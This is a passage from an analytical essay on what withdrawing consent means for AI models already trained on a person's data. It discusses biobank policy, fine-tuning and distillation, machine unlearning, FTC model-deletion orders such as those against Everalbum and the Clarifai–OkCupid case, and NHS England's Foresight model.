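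The AI policy does not cover what happens to returned weights when a participant withdraws. A rule would have to come from elsewhere, such as the agreement that researchers sign. UK Biobank's general terms for participants could be read as either allowing or forbidding it to keep sharing the weights. The exception for analyses already done could cover them, since they are the result of a finished analysis. But someone who chooses "no further use" also expects UK Biobank to stop giving their data to new projects. If it gave the weights to a new project in 2027, that project would receive something derived partly from the data of a person who withdrew in 2026, even though it could not access that person's record.

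The policy's label for the weights supports the participant here, since UK Biobank treats them as one more variable that it can distribute. But if UK Biobank withheld every set of weights that a withdrawn participant had influenced, it would soon have few models to share unless researchers kept retraining them. Almost any model that researchers trained on the whole collection several years ago will have used data from somebody who has since withdrawn.

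### A published average, a cell line and a model in service

The argument that stopping future use is enough relies heavily on comparing a trained model to a published study. Nobody expects a journal to retract an average because one participant has withdrawn. Critics can reply that a study is finished, whereas a deployed model produces something new every time it runs, so each run is a new use of the data. A stored cell line is another useful comparison, because laboratories keep using it for years after the donation.

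| | Published average | Stored cell line | Model in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| What remains of the person | A tiny share of one number | Living cells with the donor's genes | A small influence on many weights, and sometimes a memorised record |
| What people do with it later | Read it, cite it and apply it | Run new experiments on the cells | Obtain predictions about new people |
| Who can stop its use | Nobody, once readers have copies | Each laboratory that holds the cells | The developer, unless others have copies of the weights |
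| How to take one person out | Recalculate from the remaining data and publish a new figure | Impossible, since every cell comes from the donor | Retrain, or use an unlearning method |

Making new predictions doesn't by itself make a model different from a published study. Suppose researchers use biobank data to work out a formula for heart disease risk that multiplies a patient's age by one number and blood pressure by another, and they publish it in a journal. Doctors then use the formula to predict the risk for new patients. The formula is a small trained model, and the numbers in it are its weights. Few people would accept that every doctor who applies it is using the participants' data again, or that doctors should stop when one participant withdraws. If running a small model isn't a new use of the data, it is hard to see why running a large one would be.

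But a large neural network may memorise a patient's record so exactly that the right prompt reproduces it. Whoever runs that model can obtain the record, much as a laboratory with a cell line has the donor's actual cells. Running the model then uses the person's data in the ordinary sense, and the comparison with a published average fails. Because this depends on the model, a developer who relies on the comparison should first test for memorisation, as Kota recommends.

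Somebody often still controls a model in service, which also makes it different from a study. The journal can't take the formula back from every doctor who has copied it, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, restrict it to certain customers or replace it, so keeping it running is a choice. The argument that nobody can undo the past therefore applies only to the training and the predictions people have already received. To justify making more predictions, the company has to rely on its users' interests and its own costs, which may well be good enough reasons. If the company has published the weights, it can't take back every copy, just as the journal can't take back the formula.

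The scope of the original consent matters too. Someone who agrees to let a developer train a diagnostic model has presumably agreed to let doctors use it, since the training would otherwise be pointless. This commits the contributor much as the loan committed the car's owner, except that the loan had an end date and many models don't. A reasonable reading is that contributors agree to the model being used for its normal working life, for the purposes the developer explained. Under that reading, the developer needn't switch the model off when one person withdraws, but can't keep it indefinitely or sell it for purposes the contributors never heard about.

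### When one contribution makes no difference

Some contributors object to taking part in a model even though they know their record makes no difference to it. A participant who left UK Biobank over the insurers may realise that nobody's premium would change if a developer removed her record. She is troubled that she helped to make something she thinks is wrong. She is like someone who signs an open letter with 10,000 others and later finds its organisers using it for a campaign she opposes. The letter would be just as persuasive without her name, but she has a good reason to want her name removed.

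The resemblance is only partial. Readers of the letter can see from her name that she supports the campaign, but nobody can tell from a model's weights that she contributed. Retraining also wouldn't change the past, because she would still have helped to build the first version. And once she has asked to leave, the developer is responsible for keeping her contribution in the model. Complicity therefore adds little to the dispute over whether running the model uses her data. If it does, the developer is now acting without her permission, and she has a complaint even if her record has no noticeable effect. If it doesn't, she may regret having joined, but the developer doesn't wrong her by continuing to run the model.

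Kota answers requests for retraining by saying that one person's influence is already diluted across billions of weights. This is a good answer to someone who fears exposure or some other harm, if the model hasn't memorised their record, but it doesn't address a complaint about permission. If Bethany has told her neighbour to stay off her lawn, he wrongs her by crossing it even if he leaves no footprints. The small size of a person's contribution can limit how much a developer should have to spend on removing it, but it doesn't show that the developer still has permission to use it.

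The argument from small contributions also weakens when many people leave together. Suppose 200 of a biobank's 500,000 participants have a rare disease, and a model trained on the whole collection predicts how the disease will progress. Each of the 200 supplied 0.0002% of all the records but 0.5% of the records about the disease. Retraining without one of them would barely change the predictions, but if all 200 left, a model trained on the remaining records would have no cases to learn from. A developer who considered the requests one at a time could refuse to retrain each time because the effect would be negligible, and so keep an ability that came entirely from people who had withdrawn.

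Kota's condition that the request come from a single person allows for this, but it leaves open how many requests are too many. A developer would have to count withdrawals across the whole dataset and within smaller groups, and decide in advance what share would trigger retraining. If the 0.4% of participants who have fully withdrawn from UK Biobank resemble the rest, removing their data would probably change most models very little. The same number of withdrawals from a single ethnic group or among patients with one disease could matter a great deal.

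Retraining without the 200 patients' records would then deprive future patients with the same disease of the predictions. Misek and colleagues warn that widespread opt-outs shrink samples and make them less representative, and that the effects are especially serious for cancer and rare diseases. The harm to future patients is a reason to find out why a whole group wants to leave, and perhaps to keep using the model for treatment while a replacement is under way, but it isn't evidence that the group's contribution was small.

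### Fine-tuning, distillation and new products

Excluding a record from future use takes full effect only when the developer retires the models already trained on it. If a company replaces its model every year with one trained from scratch, a withdrawn record loses its influence within about a year. But developers often build a new model from an old one, and the record's influence can then carry over.

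One way to do this is fine-tuning, in which the developer continues training an existing model on new data. The one-weight model from earlier shows what happens. There the 8 raised the final weight from 2 to 3.5, an influence of 1.5. Suppose its contributor withdraws, and the developer then fine-tunes the old model on a new record, a 6. The weight moves halfway from 3.5 to 6 and ends at 4.75. If the developer had started from the model without the 8, the weight would have moved from 2 to 4. The developer left the 8 out of the new run, but half of its influence, 0.75, is still there. Each further record halves what is left, so after *n* new records the influence is

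$$\frac{1.5}{2^n}$$

It falls below 0.002 after ten records but never reaches zero. Larger models don't follow this formula, and some of what they learn early can last through a lot of later training.

Song and colleagues found that data used to train a robot model can still help when the model is later fine-tuned on new tasks. They first trained a model on recordings of 41 tasks, with up to 100 recordings of each, and then fine-tuned it on two new tasks. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same starting model without the first stage. With 50, 100 or 200 recordings of a new task, the model trained in both stages failed less often, although the gap narrowed as the number of recordings grew. If a participant had withdrawn between the two stages, the team could have kept that person's recordings out of the fine-tuning and still benefited from them.

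Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, makes the connection even harder to see. The new model never receives the withdrawn record, and its weights may be arranged completely differently. But a new one-weight model trained to copy the old model's answer of 3.5 would reproduce all of the 8's influence. A developer could fully comply with a rule against "training on the record" and still pass on what the old model had learned from it.

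Defenders of future-use exclusion can answer that science always builds on earlier results. Researchers who improve the published heart formula don't check whether any of the original participants have since withdrawn. This argument is persuasive when the old model is public and anyone may build on it, but less so for the developer who received the withdrawal request. That developer starts the new training run after the person has withdrawn consent, and could start from a model that wasn't trained on the record. If fine-tuning and distillation didn't count as future use, a developer could pass a person's influence from one version to the next indefinitely, and the exclusion might never take full effect.

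It therefore makes sense to count both as future use when the result is a new model or product, though perhaps not when the developer is repairing an existing one. If a hospital's model misses tumours in some patients, the developer should be able to fix it by fine-tuning without first retraining it to remove the data of everyone who has withdrawn. This exception shouldn't cover a new product for a different purpose. A contributor who agreed to research on diagnosis has not agreed to insurance pricing, whether the developer trains the pricing model on the source records or on the diagnostic model's outputs. Anthropic and OpenAI promise to keep certain chats out of future training, but they don't explain on their help pages whether a future model may start from the weights or outputs of an earlier one.

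### Recognising the record when it comes back

Exclusion works only if the developer can recognise the record in later datasets. This is fairly easy when all the data come from one source that gives each person a stable number, as with projects on UK Biobank's platform. It is much harder when a developer collects data from many places, because a record it deleted from one dataset may reappear in another.

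Web image datasets have this problem on a very large scale. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, examined CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion captioned images. People had downloaded the list more than two million times by July 2025. It overlaps substantially with an earlier dataset, LAION-5B, because the makers of both used the same archive of web pages, so a photograph removed from one may still be in the other. CommonPool also contains links rather than pictures, and each developer downloads the images separately. The picture at a link can change, and the link often leads to a company that stores images for many sites, which gives little indication of who owns the photograph.

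Lee and colleagues also tested whether software could find watermarks, the marks that owners place on images to claim them. They checked 955 images from CommonPool by hand and found watermarks on 106. The program with the best overall score detected 59% of these, and about half of the images it flagged had no watermark. Anyone who relies on software to detect owners' refusals from images alone will therefore miss many of them. A developer with a copy of the withdrawn photograph has an easier task, since it can search for that particular picture.

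To look for a particular picture, the developer has to keep something to compare it with. A common method is to store a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Identical files produce identical codes, so the developer can delete the photograph, keep the code and block exact copies. But the code changes if someone crops the photograph or saves it in another format. Programs that compare visual features can catch altered copies, but they also flag similar pictures of other people. They also require the developer to keep more information about the person who left.

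Health records raise the same difficulty. Two hospitals may describe the same patient in different formats and under different numbers, and de-identification removes the details that would connect the two records. Under Article 71 of the European Health Data Space regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, the opt-out therefore applies where the person's data "can be identified in a dataset". An organisation that no longer needs to know who its patients are does not have to keep identifying details just to honour opt-outs. Misek and colleagues point out that an opt-out also doesn't carry over automatically from one country to another, so a patient treated in two countries may opt out in one and still be included in the other's data.

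Measures that protect privacy can make exclusion harder. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers. This protects users, but Google says it is also why those chats remain when a user deletes their history. Anthropic does not link personal data it happens to collect from public websites to particular people, and says this limits its ability to find one person's data on request. People worried about such data can send Anthropic a screenshot of a response that contains it, but this helps only after the model has produced the information.

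These gaps also limit what an audit can prove. An auditor can check a training dataset against a list of people who have withdrawn, but will miss altered copies and records without identifiers unless the list contains enough information to recognise them. Contributors can check even less. Misek and colleagues describe plans that will let people see whether their opt-out is in force, but not which projects left their data out because of it.

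A lasting exclusion therefore requires the developer to keep a list of people who have left, as LifeGene does, and to screen its training data against that list. A person can't have this protection and also have the company delete every trace of them, because the company would then be unable to recognise their record if it turned up again.

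## The view that the model must lose what it learned or be deleted

Keeping a record out of later training does not change the model people already use. Suppose a voice actor records speech for a system that reads audiobooks aloud. Pistilli and Trevelin point out that the same model could later produce political endorsements or financial advice in the actor's voice. If she withdraws consent and the developer deletes her recordings, the system can still imitate her because it no longer needs them.

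Because of cases like this, some people think the developer must change the model itself or stop using it. The actor let the developer use her data to get a certain result, and the developer now gets that result from the model. As long as the model works partly because of her data, the developer is still benefiting from a use she no longer allows. Deleting the source record doesn't end that benefit, because the developer no longer needs the record.

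The argument is weak where it moves from "the model works partly because of her data" to "the developer is using her data". Doctors who apply a published formula for heart disease risk don't seem to be using the original participants' data, even though the formula works because of that data. This weakness hardly matters for the actor, since the voice that remains is recognisably hers, but the argument depends on this step in the case of one volunteer among 500,000, whose record barely changes any prediction.

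Pistilli and Trevelin go further and argue that people can't meaningfully withdraw consent to AI training at all. They give three reasons. The data's influence stays in the weights, and developers have no clear way to extract it. Developers also keep training and modifying their models, so what a model does drifts from what the person agreed to. And a model's outputs spread online, where other developers may collect them as training data. Undoing the effects of consent would take complete retraining, and they think even that may leave "residual effects from previously learned patterns".

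Porter and colleagues, by contrast, treat retraining from scratch as the standard for judging every other method. The two positions are compatible if "retraining" means something different in each. A model trained from random weights on only the remaining records can't contain anything that came solely from the removed one. But some of that record's influence can carry over if the developer starts from the old weights, as in fine-tuning, or trains on the old model's outputs, as in distillation.

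The claim that nobody can meaningfully withdraw is therefore too strong. It describes large models trained on web data fairly well, because retraining them is very expensive and the web already contains their outputs, but not a small hospital model that staff can retrain from their own records. Even if withdrawal were impossible, that could be a reason for developers to delete models, or only to warn people before they agree.

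### When a clinical model may have to change

Porter and colleagues think that hospitals should expect withdrawals and plan for them. They list several events that may require a developer to remove the influence of particular data from a clinical model:

- A patient withdraws from a registry or biobank, or asks for erasure.
- A community withdraws its approval. Their example is an Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander community that governs its own health data and no longer wants a diabetes model to rely on them. The duty may come from a research agreement or a community protocol rather than from data protection law.
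- The right to use the data ends or never existed, as when a licence for a set of scans expires.
- The data turn out to be wrong or harmful. An attacker may have planted false readings, or a model for detecting sepsis may have learned from mistaken diagnoses.

The hospital can correct mistaken diagnoses and retrain the model on the same patients, but if a patient withdraws, it has to remove everything that came from that patient. When a whole community withdraws, like the 200 patients with a rare disease, that may include most of what the model learned about people like them.

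Porter and colleagues say that whether a model must lose what it learned from withdrawn data depends on the context. They accept that some rules, such as the European opt-out for health data, deliberately apply only to future use. For cases where removal is necessary, they compare four methods and suggest uses for each, based on expert judgement rather than tests.

| Method | Assurance of removal | Cost | Suggested use |
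|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | Strongest: the model behaves like one trained only on the remaining data | Often days to weeks for large models | Small models, and rare requests where much is at stake |
| Approximate unlearning, which adjusts the weights to reduce the record's estimated influence | Probable, and dependent on testing | Often hours | Tools that summarise notes, and large models that predict risk from health records |
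| Partitioned training, which keeps groups of records in separate parts of the system | Removal within the affected part | Low to moderate, but the developer must plan it before training | Systems with frequent withdrawals, such as remote monitoring |
| Certified unlearning | A mathematical limit on the remaining influence | High, with a possible loss of accuracy | Very sensitive data, such as genomes or HIV registries |

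They judge that approximate unlearning reduces risk but "may be inadequate" when someone withdraws consent and wants their data erased for privacy. The developer may then have to use a certified method, retrain the model or retire it. This seems right. A safety repair succeeds if the model's predictions improve, which a hospital can measure, but a model can pass the same tests and still be influenced by the data of a patient who has withdrawn consent.

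Porter and colleagues describe certified unlearning as largely experimental for the deep neural networks that read medical scans, and partitioning helps only if the developer planned for it. A hospital with an ordinary deep model would therefore have to retrain it or retire it. If a vendor runs the model, the hospital has no access to the weights and so can't retrain it. It can only ask the vendor for evidence of removal or stop using the product.

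### How the US began ordering companies to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has already ordered companies to delete models because of the data used to train them. Lawyers call this model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement, after disgorgement, a remedy that makes wrongdoers give up their profits. In *The Deletion Remedy*, the law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2025) traces it to the FTC's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica. According to the FTC, the company falsely told Facebook users that it didn't collect identifiable information, then used their data to train algorithms for targeting advertisements. The FTC ordered the company to delete the data and any algorithms that came from them "in whole or in part".

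Earlier that year the FTC had fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without their parents' consent, but let it keep the algorithm trained on that data. One commissioner, Rohit Chopra, objected that a fine would not remove the value the algorithm had gained. He later welcomed model deletion as "an important course correction".

That comment was about Everalbum, whose app stored people's photographs. Everalbum used them to train face recognition, and the FTC alleged that it had misled users about their control over this use. The company had also let people believe that deactivating their accounts would delete their photographs, but it kept them. In 2021 the FTC ordered it to delete the photographs and any models it had developed with them. In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers and its subsidiary Kurbo agreed to a similar order, after the FTC accused them of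 unlawfully collecting children's data through a weight-loss app.

Deletion orders became fairly common after that, though their terms varied. In 2023 the camera maker Ring had to delete models based on customers' videos unless deletion was technically infeasible. In 2024 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete models derived from customers' images, after the FTC accused it of using a face recognition system that wrongly identified shoppers as criminals. When Wilf-Townsend wrote, no company had challenged the FTC's authority to order deletion, and no court had ruled on it.

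The FTC hasn't always required companies to delete their models. In 2023 it accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa devices and deceiving parents about deleting them. The resulting order let Amazon keep its existing models and only prohibited it from using deleted recordings to build or improve models later, which is a future-use exclusion. People in both the Everalbum and Amazon cases had tried to leave or to have data deleted, yet the FTC required only Everalbum to delete its models.

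### Clarifai and the OkCupid photographs

A 2026 case shows that a company may delete models without being ordered to. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, the head of Clarifai, an AI company, emailed a founder of the dating site OkCupid in September 2014 to ask for large sets of users' photographs. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million photographs, with demographic and location data, without a formal agreement or any limits on their use. In its privacy policy, OkCupid had promised not to share personal information with companies like Clarifai without telling users and letting them opt out.

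The FTC accused Humor Rainbow, which runs OkCupid, and its affiliate Match Group Americas of deceiving users. It did not accuse Clarifai of anything, and the complaint contains no allegation about models trained on the photographs. The two companies settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) forbids the companies behind OkCupid to misrepresent how it collects, uses, shares or deletes personal information, and requires them to keep records and report on their compliance. It doesn't require anyone to delete photographs or models, and it places no duties on Clarifai. The law firm Venable observed that the order also doesn't require the companies to notify anyone, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). When the FTC announced the settlement in March 2026,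 it noted that such an order becomes binding only when a judge approves and signs it.

The evidence of deletion comes from Clarifai's own statements, reported in Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*. On 7 April Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the photographs and had never shared the data with anyone else. As Reuters describes it, the certification to the FTC covered the data but not the models. Clarifai did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use.

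By then eleven and a half years had passed since Clarifai asked for the photographs. A face recognition model from 2014 would probably have had little commercial value left, so deleting it may have cost the company almost nothing. Clarifai's assurance that it hadn't shared the data doesn't rule out that it shared the models or built later ones from them. An OkCupid user who objected in 2019, when *The New York Times* reported on the photographs, would have waited almost seven years for a deletion they couldn't check.

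### Consent that was valid when given

OkCupid's users never agreed to let Clarifai have their photographs, so they had no consent to withdraw. The deletion orders that Wilf-Townsend describes also followed allegations that a company had broken the law. Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, defended the remedy by arguing that companies shouldn't profit from illegally collected data or from any algorithm they developed with it. Her argument doesn't apply to a developer who had valid consent, because the developer made no illegal gain and did nothing the law should deter. Automatic deletion might even discourage developers from asking for consent, if they could avoid the risk by relying on another legal ground.

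Wilf-Townsend also gives a reason for deletion that doesn't depend on how the developer obtained the data. A model can keep causing harm after the source records are gone, by revealing someone's information or making unwelcome inferences about people. The voice actor could rely on this reason even though she agreed to the original recordings, and so could a biobank volunteer if the model had memorised her record. But a volunteer who merely regrets taking part would find it hard to identify any harm the model still does to her.

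Some withdrawals come closer to the FTC's cases. A developer who promises to delete everything derived from a person's data, and then keeps the model, has broken that promise even if the training was lawful. Everalbum's former users had a similar complaint about their photographs. Withdrawing from UK Biobank over insurers' use of the data also comes closer to those cases, if Barn is right that the original consent didn't cover that use.

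Wilf-Townsend compares model deletion to disputes over buildings that cross a boundary. If a landowner mistakenly builds on part of a neighbour's land, courts usually don't order the structure removed when the intrusion is small and removal would be very expensive. The neighbour receives money instead. A developer who trained a model with permission seems even less at fault than the landowner, who never had permission to build.

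But a developer who told contributors that they could leave at any time knew that the permission might end. Like someone who builds a house on borrowed land, the developer is partly responsible for the high cost of removing what the model learned. This weakens the developer's complaint about cost but doesn't dispose of it, because a single contributor usually supplied only a small part of the training data.

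### Deleting a whole model over one record

Wilf-Townsend's main objection is that deletion can be far out of proportion to the wrong. The FTC's usual wording covers any model trained even partly on unlawful data, which Wilf-Townsend calls a "no bad bytes" rule. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.18 million tokens, or 0.000009% of that. If training on Shakespeare had been unlawful, the rule would require OpenAI to destroy the whole model, even though his works contributed almost nothing to its ability to write code or translate documents.

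One participant's share of UK Biobank's records is about twenty times larger than this, but still tiny. If every withdrawal meant deleting every model trained on the whole collection, such models could hardly exist. In the month after the listings of April 2026, UK Biobank confirmed roughly five withdrawals a day, so researchers would have had to abandon each replacement before they finished training it.

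Wilf-Townsend warns that a strict rule would also let anyone with a small claim threaten a company's most valuable asset and demand a large payment to drop the case. This danger would be greater with withdrawal than with unlawful data, because a person who withdraws consent usually doesn't have to prove wrongdoing or even give a reason.

Supporters of deletion can reasonably reply that fines often fail to deter large companies and that courts struggle to put a price on a loss of privacy. Deletion avoids having to calculate a fine or value the loss. Wilf-Townsend also accepts that the deletion orders in cases such as Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum were plausibly proportionate, since those companies had built specialised models that depended heavily on the disputed data. But the deterrence argument applies to companies that break the law, so it offers little support for deleting a model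 after an ordinary withdrawal of consent.

In *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025), the legal scholar Christina Lee objects that the remedy often doesn't fit the harm and burdens the wrong people. She distinguishes deleting a model because of how its developer obtained the data, which resembles taking back stolen profits, from deleting it because of what it does, which resembles a product recall. Because different companies may supply the data, the model and the finished product, deleting one company's model for either reason can disable the products of others that did nothing wrong, while the company at fault loses little.

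The Clarifai case fits this objection quite well. The FTC accused OkCupid's operators, who had no models to lose, while Clarifai deleted its models without being accused of anything. But Clarifai had played a part by asking for the photographs. If it had sold the models to other businesses, those customers would have had a better claim to innocence.

Lee also points out that the remedy can be judged against alternatives other than having no model at all. If one of UK Biobank's volunteers had refused to join, researchers would have trained their models on everyone else's data. Retraining a model without her record after she withdraws therefore gives her what refusing would have given her, and deleting the model gives her more. This makes removing a record's influence easier to justify than deleting the model, unless the developer can't or won't remove that influence.

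Sometimes the model couldn't have been built if people had refused. If the actor had declined, the developer couldn't have made a copy of her voice, so deleting the copy is proportionate. The same is true when all 200 patients with a rare disease withdraw from a model built solely to predict its course. The size of the remedy should depend on what the developer could have built without everyone who withdrew, which may be much less than the sum of their individual influences suggests.

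Patients and other users can also suffer when a model changes or disappears. Porter and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer model that unlearns the melanoma cases of one group and then performs worse for other patients with similar skin. They recommend that a hospital decide at the start whether to keep using, restrict or suspend a model while it deals with a request, and that it check how well the new version works for different groups before releasing it. This is a reasonable way to avoid the harm of sudden deletion, but it justifies keeping the old model only while the hospital trains a replacement.

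Wilf-Townsend proposes that judges consider how much of the model's value came from the disputed data, how blameworthy the developer was, who would be harmed by ordering or refusing deletion, and whether a milder remedy would work. Under this test, one person withdrawing consent would almost never lead to the deletion of a large model trained with valid consent. The exception would be a model that keeps exposing or harming that person in a way the developer can't otherwise prevent. Wilf-Townsend adds that many small harms may together justify a remedy that no single claim could, which would help large groups who withdraw together.

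Even a justified deletion order may not eliminate every copy of a model. If a court ordered Meta to delete its Llama model, which Meta has released to the public, the order wouldn't normally bind the many other people who have downloaded the weights.

### Whether unlearning would satisfy the law

Unlearning a record probably wouldn't satisfy an order in the FTC's usual terms, which cover any model that a company developed "in whole or in part" with the data. The order depends on how the company made the model, and changing the weights afterwards doesn't alter that. The company would apparently have to delete the model even if the unlearning worked perfectly, but could keep a new model trained from scratch on the remaining data, although the two might behave identically.

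Judges who aren't bound by that wording would have more freedom. Wilf-Townsend suggests they consider filters, further fine-tuning or unlearning if one of these would deal with the harm at less cost. But Wilf-Townsend notes that current unlearning methods remove information imperfectly and can make models perform worse.

Under European data protection law, a model's treatment depends on whether it still involves personal data, rather than on how it was made. Porter and colleagues report that it is still legally untested whether the right to erasure extends to a model's weights. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, wants them to assess each model individually. The UK's regulator says people's rights may apply where a model itself contains personal data. On this approach, approximate unlearning might be enough if nobody could obtain anything about the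 person from the model afterwards. The developer could then meet its legal duty while leaving some of the influence the contributor wanted removed.

According to Pistilli and Trevelin, France's regulator made a more demanding recommendation in 2024. It advised developers who still have their training data to retrain their models periodically, unless this would be disproportionate, so that they can act on requests for erasure or correction. Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that this is practical, because frequent retraining takes a lot of money and energy, and volunteers who maintain free models may have neither the funds nor the equipment. But one retraining run can remove the data of everyone who has left since the last one, so a single run would have been enough for everyone who left UK Biobank in the spring of 2026.

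Developers who choose unlearning also have no official standard for judging whether it worked. Porter and colleagues found that the EU's AI Act and US guidance on updating medical AI require things such as record-keeping, risk management and criteria for acceptable changes. Neither explains how to show that unlearning has worked without making the model less safe. A hospital that makes its model unlearn a patient's record can document each step but can't be sure a regulator would accept the result.

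## The view that trained weights are no longer anyone's data

Some developers and regulators think a trained model's weights normally hold no information about any individual patient, because training turns a large number of records into general statistics. On this view, if nobody can recover a patient's record from the weights, there is nothing to remove when the patient withdraws consent, and nobody has to make the model unlearn the record.

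The five ages from earlier show why this is plausible. Someone who learns only that the mean age is 50 can't tell that one of the five people is 70. Weights also summarize many people's records, though in a much more complicated way. European data protection law covers only information about identifiable people, so it doesn't apply to anonymous data. If weights are anonymous, an erasure request covers the source record but not the model.

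The same ages show where the argument can fail. Anyone who knows the other four ages, which total 180, can multiply the average of 50 by 5, subtract 180 and find that the fifth person is 70. Whether a summary is anonymous therefore depends on what other people know and on how many records it combines. With 500,000 records, nobody could know all the others, so an ordinary average would be safe.

The data protection authority of the German state of Hamburg gave an early official statement of this view in its July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*. The authority concluded that a language model stores no personal data, because its weights reflect how tokens, or pieces of text, tend to follow one another. People would then have rights over what users type into a system and what comes out, but not over the model itself. A model may sometimes print a real person's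 details, but the authority didn't accept this as proof of storage, because the match could be a coincidence. It added that unlawful training doesn't make later use of the model unlawful. On this view, even people whose data a developer took without asking could complain only about the training and the outputs.

California's lawmakers took nearly the opposite view. The state's privacy act covers personal information in "abstract digital formats", which include AI systems that can output that information, according to Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data*.

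### Foresight

NHS England, which runs the country's health service, relied on a stronger version of the argument in the case of Foresight, an AI model. It treated the patients' records as anonymous even before training began.

Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained Foresight to predict the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. They used de-identified data on about 57 million people, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*. The data contained over 10 billion events from November 2018 to December 2023, such as admissions, diagnoses and prescriptions. A poster by the team, *Foresight-SDE*, instead gives 51 million patients and 13 billion events.

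The team hoped to predict hospital admissions, heart attacks and new diagnoses for groups of patients. King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) explains that the team wanted data on the whole population so that the model would also work for minority groups and people with rare diseases, whom research often leaves out. The data and the model stay inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a computer system that only approved researchers may use.

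Other teams have trained similar models. *TWICE* (2026) lists several, including Delphi-2M, which was trained on data from 400,000 UK Biobank participants to predict which of more than 1,000 diseases a person will get next. Another, CoMET, was trained on data from 118 million patients in 310 health systems.

### Which opt-outs counted

Nobody asked the 57 million patients for consent, so they could refuse only by opting out. Patients in England can opt out in two ways, only one of which affected Foresight. The numbers come from *Opt out rates over time* (2026) by medConfidential, a group that campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records.

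| Opt-out | What it is meant to stop | Patients, March 2025 | Effect on Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP data opt-out ("Type 1") | A family doctor's practice passing on the record for purposes other than care | 2.0 million (3.3%) | Kept the GP record out |
| National data opt-out | The health service using confidential patient information for research and planning | 3.46 million (5.6%) | None |

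Even the GP opt-out probably had a limited effect. Foresight also learned from hospital admissions and vaccinations, which don't come from the GP's record.

NHS England had two grounds for disregarding the national opt-out. First, it had collected the GP data in 2020 for research on Covid-19, and the opt-out doesn't apply to pandemic uses. The group medConfidential accepted this exception for real pandemic research in its July 2025 complaint, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations*, but doubted that Foresight qualified. Second, according to the news site DESIblitz, NHS England held that the GDPR did not apply because the data were anonymised.

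Anonymity, like Kota's point about diluted influence, addresses the concerns of patients who fear exposure but not of those who opted out because they didn't want to contribute to research at all. The share of patients with a national opt-out rose from 2.2% to about 5.4% in 2021, when the health service launched a plan to collect GP records centrally and dropped it within weeks. Many of these people were presumably objecting to the collection itself. They also greatly outnumber the roughly 2,000 people who have fully withdrawn from UK Biobank, so NHS England couldn't have argued that hardly anybody minds.

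Respecting the national opt-out would have been easy before training, because NHS England decides whether to apply it and could have filtered the records before researchers saw them. According to ZME Science, nobody could remove a patient's data from the model after training. That is true of the existing weights, but the team trained several versions, at least one of them on the full dataset, and could have left people out of the next one.

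### The doctors' objection and the pause

Family doctors objected to the purpose of the training. The joint GP computing committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) learned only afterwards that researchers had used the pandemic data to train an AI model. GPs are legally responsible for their patients' records, and the RCGP (2025) wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data beyond its agreed scope. The committee asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

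Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reported on 4 June that NHS England had agreed to the pause. NHS England said that its data protection officer would review the project, and that an advisory group of GPs had reviewed the agreement under which the researchers received the data. medConfidential replied that the group's public minutes contain no discussion of the AI model. Both accounts could be accurate, because the group discussed the overall agreement in 2020 and 2021, before the Foresight project started in 2023.

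If the doctors are right about the scope, every patient in the pandemic data can object that nobody told them about this use, whether or not they opted out. UK Biobank's volunteers may have the same kind of complaint about insurers. Anonymous weights wouldn't settle the patients' objection either. The researchers described their work as restricted to Covid-related research, but they also announced that the model could help the health service prevent disease in general.

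The project was still paused when medConfidential wrote about it again in *The Adolescent Health Study*. The article is openly hostile to the researchers, but it quotes at length from a preprint they published in August 2026. By the time of the pause, the researchers had generated several sets of predictions about Covid-19 outcomes and measured how accurate the predictions were. They had not yet asked NHS England to check any results for release, so nobody outside the environment could verify how well the model works. medConfidential also reports that a new official direction in 2026 allowed wider reuse of the pandemic GP data. The direction may settle what researchers can do with the data in future, but it came after the model had been trained.

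### De-identified records and anonymous records

medConfidential argues that the records were never anonymous. NHS England removes each patient's name, address, date of birth and NHS number and replaces them with a code, which lawyers call pseudonymisation. The other fields stay as they were, and the code connects them all. The complaint gives the example of a woman who has had three children. NHS England has removed the children's dates of birth, but the dates of her maternity care remain and almost certainly belong to nobody else.

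A rough calculation supports this. Foresight's data cover about 1,890 days. Even if births must be at least 300 days apart, there are more than 350 million possible sets of three dates, which is several times the population of England. A neighbour or former partner who knew the children's birthdays and had access to the data could therefore pick out her record and read every other diagnosis in it.

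This is strong evidence against calling the records anonymous, and the complaint quotes ICO guidance that pseudonymised data are still personal data. But the evidence concerns the source records, not the model. A model can learn from personal data and contain none, just as a group's mean age doesn't reveal who is 70. If medConfidential is right, NHS England loses its stronger argument but could still rely on Hamburg's.

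medConfidential is less consistent about the weights themselves. In medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), it calls the model a large file that "may include patient data", but also states as fact that very large models of this kind have patient data embedded in them, in a way that nobody can check. It proposes that researchers take only tested findings out of the secure environment. NHS England had so far refused to let the model out. That is a sensible precaution, but it fits badly with the claim that nothing in the project is personal data.

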